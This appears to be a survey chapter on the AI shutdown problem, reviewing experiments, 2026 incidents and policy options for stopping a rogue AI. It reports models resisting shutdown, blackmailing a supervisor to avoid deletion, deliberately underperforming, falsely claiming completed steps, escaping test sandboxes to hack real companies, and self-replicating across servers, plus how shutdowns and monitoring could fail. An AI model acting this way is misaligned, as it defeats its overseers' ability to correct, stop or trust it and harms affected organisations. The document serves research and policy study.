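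Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. They chose not to use it because an agent that maximised it would have to prefer longer runs, which they want to avoid. A neutral agent loses usefulness only where its own choice determines how long it runs. The loss may therefore be small for supervised work, where operators decide the length, and large for an agent that people leave to manage its own time.

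Neutrality could also fail in a subtler way. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a LessWrong post, describes an agent that keeps the overall chance of shutdown the same but gets people to press the button when its work is going badly and prevents them when it is going well. Its operators would lose control of the switch even though the agent gained no running time on average. Thornley replied in the comments that interference uses up resources, and that an agent trained as he proposes would not accept a worse result at every possible running time just to shift the odds between those times.

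A more radical idea is to make shutdown the agent's main goal and useful work only its second choice. Conitzer imagines placing an AI in a weak enclosure, with a shutdown button just outside. An AI too weak to get out would do its work, but one strong enough to escape would press the button, so an AI that became dangerously capable would shut itself down. He lists many ways this could go wrong. The AI might do a lot of damage on its way to the button, or build other systems to make sure it stayed off. Its operators might also respond to each shutdown by strengthening the enclosure and restarting the AI, until it was too capable for the scheme to work.

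### The first shutdown experiments

In the best-known experiment, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

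The models had been told to complete a task, but not that the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the instruction said to allow it even at the expense of the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate dropped to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above every other instruction.

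Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the remaining resistance came from a misunderstanding. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared when they told three leading models to comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that the shutdown was happening because the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model protecting its own existence should have resisted more after hearing that.

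Thorstad concludes that the experiment is poor evidence of a catastrophic danger. It covers one harmless task, most of the persistent resistance came from one model, and clearer wording largely removed that resistance. These points are fair, but an operator in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording. A system that keeps running because it misunderstood the order does as much damage in the meantime as one that keeps running deliberately.

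Lynch and colleagues (2025), working with Anthropic, gave a model more obvious reasons to resist. They let Claude Opus 4 read fictional company emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that instructing the model not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not prevent it.

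The scenario is so contrived that a model might well have treated it as a story, but Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor more often when it wrote that it took the situation to be real. Zhang and colleagues cite a rate of 55.1% in those runs, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that someone was testing it. Nobody controlled which it wrote, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap is a reason to suspect that tests make models look safer than they are.

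### Models of 2026 under direct orders

Newer studies cover many more situations. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop at various points in records of agents at work, then observed what the model did next. They used 50 tasks from each of three collections: software repairs, work at a command line, and real sessions between developers and a coding assistant. They tested seven models with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

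The models complied with nearly all the requests, failing in 0.8% of tests on the software repairs, 1.4% on the real sessions and 3.6% on the command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of tests on each of the three. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

Biyani and colleagues also ran tests in which the models had no way to check a request, and others in which a request to stop was hidden in a file or search result that the model read during its work. A model ought to ignore the hidden ones, since anyone could have planted them. These are the results for the command-line tasks:

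| Model | Did not stop, could check the request | Did not stop, could not check it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

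Claude Fable 5 kept working after a shutdown request in almost a quarter of cases when it could not verify the request, and in none when it could. This was evidently caution about unverified requests, which a developer would want in an agent that reads untrusted files. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly everyone. If an agent obeys every shutdown request, its owner can easily stop it, but so can anybody who can get text in front of it. Much of the apparent resistance in tests without signatures may therefore be sensible caution, and developers can remove that part by giving agents a reliable way to recognise a genuine order.

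Some resistance remained even then. In the real sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and been told it was genuine. When models gave a reason, it was often that the task came first or was nearly finished. One order to stop mentioned that the budget was almost gone, and Kimi K3 treated this as a reason to finish quickly before the money ran out. These reasons are close to Omohundro's argument, since the models put the goal ahead of obeying the order to stop, but the goal was an ordinary one set by the user.

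### When the decision is left to the agent

Zhang and colleagues found far more resistance. They tested fifteen models in 142 scenarios. In each, a simulated person raises a problem, the agent discovers that solving it will harm the agent's own position, and the person then leaves the matter to the agent. In one, an AI working in a hospital pharmacy has to report a safety incident involving its own dose checks. The researchers counted as resistance any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason.

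Agents did this in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, and in 70% of those cases the step the person needed never happened. The rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had ignored only about 1% of direct orders in Biyani and colleagues' command-line tests. The two studies differ in many ways, but they suggest that a model can be very obedient when told to stop and still be unreliable when asked to judge whether it should. Companies that let AI agents evaluate or supervise themselves would be relying on that judgment.

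The high rates need some discounting. The researchers built most of the scenarios to put pressure on the agent, so 26.4% does not estimate how often agents resist in ordinary use. They also counted an agent as delaying when it handed the decision back to the person. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but 43% of the cases counted against it were of this kind, and many people would be glad to have an AI ask before acting. Once the agent had the decision, the simulated person never replied, whereas a real person could have repeated the order.

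The study is most useful as evidence of what causes resistance, because the researchers changed one feature at a time in twelve scenarios. The largest effect came when the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, which reduced the share of runs in which it blocked the necessary step from 24% to 12%. This is hard to reconcile with Rajamanoharan and Nanda's finding that models complied after learning that they would be wiped, although those models had a clear order to follow, whereas these agents had a choice.

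Other comparisons kept the task the same and changed what would be lost. Agents taking a short knowledge test deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of runs when a high score would get them replaced and deleted, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. But a coding agent that had to uninstall itself resisted in only 10% of runs, and in 54% when its memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In another comparison, agents resisted a cost cut more often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) than when it would remove the agent itself (51%).

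Agents sometimes act to protect themselves, but at least as often they act to protect a task or other people. An agent with the second kind of motive is not obviously easier to stop. As in the example of the toddler's car, it overrides a person because it expects the person's choice to turn out badly. The two kinds of motive do respond to different remedies. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering what the agent stood to lose reduced the cases in which it cited its own fate, but not those in which it cited the task. Cases of the latter kind became rarer when the work was less likely to fail without the agent, or when the agent had less freedom in how to do it.

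Reading what the agents wrote was a poor way to detect self-preservation. In 35% of such cases, the agent promised to take the required step and never did, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have taken a step. An operator would need a record of the agent's actions that the agent could not alter.

None of these systems is a superintelligence, and their resistance was often clumsy. The tests cover only part of what the theory predicts. Biyani and colleagues studied goals that a user had set, so their results give little information about an agent with hidden aims waiting to make Bostrom's treacherous turn. They also measured only what happened after a request arrived, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would have scored as perfectly compliant.

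## Whether a running AI could spread beyond its owners' reach

An AI that never resists an order to stop can still be hard to remove. Officials at Britain's Foreign Office asked Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, whether they could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. *Can't we just unplug it?* (Sourbut, 2023) describes six properties that make something hard to shut down, with most examples from outside computing.

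| Property | How it hinders a shutdown | Example | Who has most reason to add it to an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | It does its damage before anyone can react | A flash flood | Developers |
| Going unnoticed | Nobody sees its power or its danger in time | A treacherous coup | The system |
| Redundancy | The rest keeps working when one part fails | The internet | Developers |
| Dependence | Switching it off hurts people who rely on it | A large bank | Developers |
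| Defence | It fights back, or deters people from trying | An army | The system |
| Replication | New copies appear as people remove old ones | An invasive weed | The system |

Speed, redundancy or dependence alone can be enough to make a system hard to stop, and all three come from ordinary engineering and business. Software engineers treat it as a serious flaw if one failure can stop a whole service, and they plan for the possibility that somebody will unplug some of the machines. Companies that compete for customers also want fast systems that people come to rely on.

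Developers have mixed reasons to add the other three, while a system pursuing a goal could benefit from all of them. Sourbut thinks these will mostly appear once an AI understands its own situation, though mistakes or malice could bring them sooner. The division is not exact, because people already copy models for their own purposes, and an AI could go unnoticed without trying if nobody checked what it was doing.

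Replication gets special attention because it tends to produce the others. Copies provide redundancy, and their growth is easy to miss at first and then very fast. If every copy made one more each day, a single copy would become 1,024 in ten days, and half of them would appear on the last day.

### What a copy needs

A copy of an AI's weights can't run without suitable chips and software. Even a running copy lacks the original's user accounts, permissions and unfinished work unless somebody or something transfers those too.

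Many AI agents could not copy their own weights. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a language model cannot normally read its own weights, although an agent with access to the machine that stores them could copy them like any other file. The leading commercial models stay on their companies' servers and work on outside systems through a connection. An agent run this way can do damage on another continent, but it stops when the company ends its process.

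Exact copies of a model can do more work than one, but they are no more capable. They also share the same faults, so a method of detecting or disabling one may work on all of them. Hintze notes that exact copies cannot evolve, because natural selection requires differences between them.

A model could instead train a successor. Hintze asked leading models to write a program that trains a small network to reproduce that same program, and five succeeded. But these networks had at most about 1.2 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and could do nothing except reproduce the program. When Hintze had a language model teach a new one, this took billions of words and word fragments and days of computing, even though the model was one of the smallest available. The new model learned only part of the old one's knowledge. So for now, a large model could spread only as exact copies.

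The size of those copies limits where they can run. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. An accelerator, the kind of chip that runs large models, may have 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least eight of them to load, which leaves 128 gigabytes for the text it is working on. Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut the number to four, usually with some loss of quality. Software can also split a model between distant machines, but the model would then run much more slowly.

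No phone, laptop or ordinary office server could hold such a model. Moving it would take over two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and running it would be expensive. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put the rent for two 80-gigabyte accelerators at $5 to $8 an hour in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. At the same price per chip, eight would cost between $14,000 and $23,000 a month. A rogue copy would have to earn that money, or steal computing power from an owner who didn't notice.

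Hintze concludes that the secret spread of a current model would be easy to detect. Air and colleagues are less confident, because large file transfers and busy accelerators are routine in data centres that run AI. The difficulty seems to depend on where the model runs. A trillion-parameter model would be conspicuous at a hospital but not at a cloud company where thousands of customers run similar workloads, at least while someone paid for the computing.

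Smaller models can run on far more machines. Air and colleagues used a 122-billion-parameter model that takes up about 119 gigabytes and fits on two accelerators, and a 27-billion-parameter model that fits on one. They think the smaller model could run on the best consumer hardware.

Once a developer has released a model's weights, strangers have copies, so the model can spread without escaping. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that two recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. According to AISI, the gap was six to ten months in 2025. If the gap stays this narrow, open models will be as good at hacking as today's best models by the middle of 2027. However, AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made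 in spring 2026.

### Tests of self-replication

AISI's RepliBench, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in 2025, broke self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting them up on new computers and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. A model can reach that threshold while failing most tries, because a 7% success rate on independent tries gives it about an even chance of at least one success in ten. RepliBench scored the tasks separately, so it did not measure how often a model could complete them all in a row.

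In another study from 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues gave an open model access to a new machine, and it copied itself there 70% of the time. Air and colleagues instead required their agents to break into the target machine first, then install a complete working model on it.

The Qwen models in their study, which are open, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so they copied the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. These are the results for seven of the models, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

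| Model | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 58% | 33% |

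The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. The earlier Claude models broke in every time but failed at moving a very large file and getting the software to run, which suggests that their weakness was ordinary engineering rather than hacking. Developers want to improve those engineering skills, so they may make their models better at replication without intending to.

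Air and colleagues also showed that the copies could copy themselves. They gave a single instruction to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland and then to India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human help.

The researchers made the targets easy, however. Each had one simple flaw, no defences and suitable chips, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. They did not test whether the agent could find vulnerable servers with suitable chips by itself, which they expect would be the main obstacle outside a laboratory. Few servers reachable from the internet have such chips today.

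A population of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one other before somebody removes it. In a version of the test where each copy had to launch the next attack itself, the 122-billion-parameter model succeeded in 2 of 32 runs. At that rate, each new copy would take around 16 attempts. The main obstacle could be finding 16 suitable targets rather than having enough time, since one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

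All these agents were following instructions, so the results don't show whether they would choose to replicate on their own. Other experiments suggest that the choice depends heavily on the situation. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu, Guo and Shao (2025) gave models control of a group of servers and pressured them to keep a service running, and more than half of the models tried to replicate. Greenblatt and colleagues reported in 2024 that Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after they had trained it on documents saying it would be retrained to obey harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5%. Success on AISI's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but AISI saw no spontaneous attempts.

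Despite these improvements, Air and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have both stopped treating self-replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards.

### Break-ins during tests

In summer 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. The July attack on Hugging Face was the only case in which the companies described a model forcing its way out of isolation. OpenAI reported that its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring. An agent with those credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring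 meant to catch it.

The attack prompted Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude took passwords and data from a company. In another, it put malicious software online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. None of the models copied itself to an outside computer.

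In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched far more widely and found nothing else as serious. The models had not tried to hide what they did, yet Anthropic took months to notice some of it, and the two affected organisations it had reached by July had noticed nothing. An AI can therefore have Sourbut's second property without trying to.

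Anthropic first explained the incidents mainly as operational mistakes. In September, after a closer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had dismissed strong evidence that their targets were real. One model stopped when it realized this, but it usually carried on when researchers reran parts of the episode. Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal beyond its assigned exercise. The agents spread into other systems because they were trying too hard to finish a task. This is reassuring about hidden aims, but it also means that an agent can spread this way while pursuing an ordinary task.

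Meta and Google had similar incidents. In August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company (ABC News, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). This also happened in a test run by Irregular, according to TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026). In September, Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reported that Gemini had broken into three companies. Moon's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a configuration mistake by Google's testing partner.

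AISI also had an incident in July, though it had given the agents internet access on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the test, spread over 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

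One agent also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Part of the first agent's work therefore remained after its process ended, although this was not replication because no weights moved. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosted the material, to remove it.

Switching the agents off was easy once people knew what was happening. AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert, and Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. Noticing the behaviour took much longer. At AISI, it had begun three days before the alert, which came from general security monitoring because nobody was watching the test itself.

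It is unclear how much newer models have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test based on the Hugging Face attack in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But later that month AISI found that, in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two tests used different situations, so both results may be correct. If so, a perfect score on a test based on one past attack is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations.

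### AISI's hardest simulated network

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took AISI five months to build. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for models to find, and its security was stronger, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical success took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). No model had completed AISI's small, weakly defended network before April.

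AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other conditions that favoured the models. No security team was watching or responding, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no real users.

The result shows that good automated security may not keep a current model out when no people are monitoring the network. It doesn't show whether the model could avoid detection, or stay in a network after people started trying to remove it. A company network may also have no machine that could run the model, in which case the model could act inside the network but would have to run elsewhere.

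To spread and stay free, a system would have to obtain its weights, find suitable machines, break into them, start a copy, pay or hide its running costs and avoid removal. Published tests cover several of these steps, mostly one or two at a time and with help on the rest. Nobody has shown a leading commercial model doing all of them against real defenders. The tested models are all far below superintelligence, so their successes are better evidence about the future than their failures. A more capable system should be able to do at least as much as they did, and might succeed where they failed. But progress in hacking has been unusually fast, and it is little guide to how quickly AI will get better at earning money or winning people's trust.

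### Electricity, chips and repairs

The strongest reason to doubt that an AI could put itself permanently out of reach is that every copy of it needs electricity, chips and repairs, and people supply all three. Whoever controls a building can cut its power, though legal and practical obstacles may get in the way. Chips also wear out, and making new ones takes advanced factories with long supply chains.

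Copying can delay the effect of hardware wear but not prevent it. Suppose a model needs eight accelerators, and each has a 5% chance of failing in any year. With no repairs, the chance that all eight still work after five years is about 13%. With 20 copies on separate servers, the chance that at least one still runs is about 94% after five years and about 4% after fifteen. An AI with neither human help nor machines that could do the same work would therefore have years but probably not decades.

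Hintze discusses the objection that language models could not count as alive because they depend on machines they did not make. The reply is that no known organism supplies everything it needs. A virus relies on its host for energy and for the machinery that copies it, and it still spreads. The comparison is imperfect because people can decide to cut off an AI, while a cell cannot decide to stop serving a virus. But people can only make that decision if they know they are serving the AI. An electricity company supplies power to a building whatever programs run inside it, and a technician who replaces a broken part may not know what the machine runs.

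An AI could also pay people, though the attempts so far have been poor. During one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account. It tried to find money to buy one, failed, and then found a free email service instead. A more capable system might not need to steal, since companies already pay for work that AI agents can do, and some customers would not ask who was doing it.

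AISI's agent also tried to persuade the maintainer of the software project, and failed. But AISI described the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases, because it depended on people being alert. Agents trying to finish an exercise within a few days are also a poor guide to what a system could achieve if it had years and could choose among many people to persuade.

Replacing people with machines is the most distant possibility. Anthropic has begun testing a standard that lets AI agents operate physical devices in laboratories and factories, but using a laboratory instrument is very far from mining materials, making chips and maintaining a power grid. Until machines can do all of that, an AI trying to keep running would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working, though not the same reason to leave them in control.

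The argument from physical dependence therefore shows that people could withdraw their support, but not that they would. Sourbut expected that people who depend on AI would be the first to make unplugging it difficult, and thought emotional attachment might matter as much as money. If enough people want a system to keep running, they will pay for its electricity and replace its chips, so it won't have to hide.

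## Whether companies and governments could carry out a shutdown

A company that controls all the servers an AI runs on can easily stop it by ending the program, disconnecting the network or cutting the power. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research institute RAND, called a local cut-off switch "probably technically trivial" in an interview for Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, since it only requires unplugging a cable. He thinks local measures could be enough for incidents like those seen so far. The break-ins of 2026 support his view, since Anthropic and AISI stopped their tests within a day of noticing what the agents had done.

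Vermeer thinks a global shutdown would be almost impossible. Many plausible emergencies would extend beyond one company's server room without reaching the whole world, and their outcome would depend on preparation, law and the willingness of particular people to act.

### What a shutdown needs

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that the simple argument for an off switch assumes people will recognise the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and be able to stop those machines without creating an even greater hazard.

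A bank whose trading program starts losing money probably meets all three conditions. The losses show up on a screen, the program runs on the bank's own servers, and the bank can manage for an afternoon without it. Suppose instead that the program has been slightly misjudging loans for a year, depends on software from three suppliers, and is needed to open the bank's branches. All three conditions are then in doubt, even though the program is no smarter and does nothing to resist a shutdown.

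The first condition is less demanding than it sounds, because people don't need to understand a problem before they stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that automatic limits can halt a system in response to a warning sign alone, and that some safeguards block dangerous actions without detecting anything. But an automatic limit covers only what somebody thought to measure. The bank could easily limit daily trading losses and never think to limit a slow drift in its lending.

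Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that spare capacity can help or hurt a shutdown. A hospital with an independent backup can keep running while engineers shut down the faulty system, but if there are extra copies of the faulty system, the engineers have to find those too.

### Six steps, from monitoring to the power grid

The most detailed study of how a government might force a shutdown is *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues at Brown University and two other universities. It covers only the United States and lists the possible responses in order of escalation, ending with the least precise and most costly.

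| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from the network and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It holds accounts or passwords that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
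| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a disconnection from the network | Internet carriers, exchanges and shared data centres | Many private firms have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut off grid electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

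The people who take the first three steps usually know the system well. From the fourth step on, the decision moves to landlords, internet carriers and electricity companies, who may never have heard of the model and have little way to judge whether the danger is real. They also have to do more damage. Shutting down a model affects its users, but cutting power to a shared building also stops every other customer's computers, possibly including a hospital's.

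Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier steps might fail and leave only the grid. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or be unable to. The AI might have turned the company's own passwords and monitoring against it. Or people might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. All four are very unlikely to happen at once by accident, but a capable AI could try to cause them by deceiving or threatening the people in charge, or by feeding them false monitoring data. This is a good reason not to treat the failures as independent and multiply their probabilities when the AI is working against its operators. It matters less for an agent that is merely careless, like most of those in the incidents of 2026.

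A hypothetical case illustrates why a shutdown could be difficult. A firm licenses a leading model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. The licence gives the model's developer no control over the finished agent. Over several weeks, the agent gets into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new accounts for itself through the firm's billing arrangements, so nobody has a full list of its access. It also starts extracting money disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs that show nothing wrong.

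This story doesn't require a superintelligence. Current models can already break into weakly defended networks, though nobody has shown one keeping up this kind of deception for weeks. The data centre's operator could still stop such a model by switching off the right machines. But somebody would have to reach the operator and persuade it to disconnect a paying customer on a stranger's word, while the customer sincerely insisted that its records looked normal. A court order would force the operator to act, but getting one would take time.

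### Why cutting the electricity may not work

Colgan and colleagues' main finding is that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could currently cut power to an escaped AI both quickly and legally. If companies refuse to act, the researchers consider the courts the realistic route to a shutdown and the grid a weak backstop. They identify five reasons an order could fail, including the difficulty of finding the AI, backup power at the site, and uncertainty about which authority could order what.

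Finding the AI is harder than finding where a company trained it. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Even if officials identify the right data centre, they may not know which machines are running the rogue AI. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators has room for 12,500 copies of a model that needs eight, so officials would have to shut down the whole site or search for the rogue copy.

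Data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running through a power cut. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running. Officials could misread grid data as showing that a data centre had shut down. In *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026), an energy analyst discusses the sudden loss of more than three gigawatts of data-centre demand in Virginia. A fall like that shows that the sites have stopped drawing power from the grid, but their computers may still be running.

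An order to cut grid power would also have to cover backup generators and fuel deliveries. If a site can run for 48 hours on stored fuel, a one-gigabit-per-second connection could carry about 21 copies of a 1,000-gigabyte model in that time, so cutting the power without cutting the network could leave plenty of time for the model to escape. Anyone able to enter the building and disable the generators could probably switch off the servers directly. Cutting grid power is most useful when the people inside refuse to cooperate, but in that case the servers would keep running until the fuel ran out.

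Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) emphasises the legal side of these findings. Even if Congress gave one official clear authority over every power line in the country, that official would still have to find the AI and deal with the generators. The legal obstacles might also matter least in the worst emergencies. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard them when facing a threat to civilisation, so they concentrate on a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable machines. Legal doubt could do real harm in that case, because officials would be most likely to hesitate while the system was still fairly easy to stop.

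The analysis also assumes that the AI can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues say that a shutdown is unlikely to work on a system that can move to new computers faster than people can find it and issue an order.

### Stopping an AI that has spread around the world

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers which options would remain if an AI had spread around the world and threatened people on a large scale. He covers only measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice, and finds three: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and other AI systems built to fight the rogue one.

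A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces a pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre conductor and could destroy small components. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside, and therefore the voltage, about tenfold. Large data centres may have this protection even if nobody planned it. Vermeer thinks nobody could know how much damage a pulse would do to real equipment without setting one off.

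Another difficulty is the number of weapons needed. A single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its maximum over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would also have to be spaced out in time, because each one disturbs the part of the atmosphere that produces the pulse, and nobody knows how long it needs to recover.

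The United States would need fewer weapons if it knew which data centres to hit, but then cutting their power would be a better option. An electromagnetic pulse would also wreck electricity networks that people need, perhaps damaging them more than it damaged the AI. Other nuclear powers would have trouble telling the attack from the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option.

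Shutting down the internet would be less destructive at first, though hospitals, banks, transport and armies all depend on it. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest network companies withdrew those announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and an AI might set up routes through smaller networks.
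- **Names.** A directory system turns website names into numerical addresses, and twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of it. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this is probably the easiest target. Other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
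- **Physical connections.** Disabling the ten or twenty largest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. There are more than a thousand exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, however, as well as satellites and private networks, so some connections would survive.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine and organise that work around the world without the internet. The method also gets weaker as the AI gets more capable, because website names exist mainly for people's convenience and a more capable AI could more easily do without them.

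Vermeer's last option is to release other AI systems against the rogue one. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another kind, hunter/killer AI, would look for the rogue AI and delete it. Both would need to be good at hacking, which Vermeer thinks would be achievable by then, since the rogue AI would presumably be good at it too.

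The hunter AI might have a large advantage in resources, because it could use whole data centres openly while the rogue AI had to steal computing power from scattered machines. But a hunter that waited for human approval might be too slow or restricted to win, and one without restrictions could become a second rogue AI. Vermeer suspects that people may not be able to build a hunter that is both capable enough and controllable enough. Although AI tools of this kind are highly speculative, he still considers them relatively more likely to work than the other two options.

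He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work against an AI that has spread globally. He also concludes that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, because a country acting alone at short notice would probably fail, and that preventing such a crisis is especially important because there is no reliable way to end one.

Vermeer's conclusions apply to an extreme case, an AI that can already survive without people to maintain its machines. No current system is close to doing this. He also leaves out local power cuts and joint action by several governments, and he suggests that planning would make other responses possible. His study is good evidence against relying on a last-minute global switch, but it doesn't show that countries that had prepared together would fail to stop such an AI.

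### A simulated crisis

RAND has also studied how people might make these decisions. In *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues report on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss possible responses and recommend one to the president.

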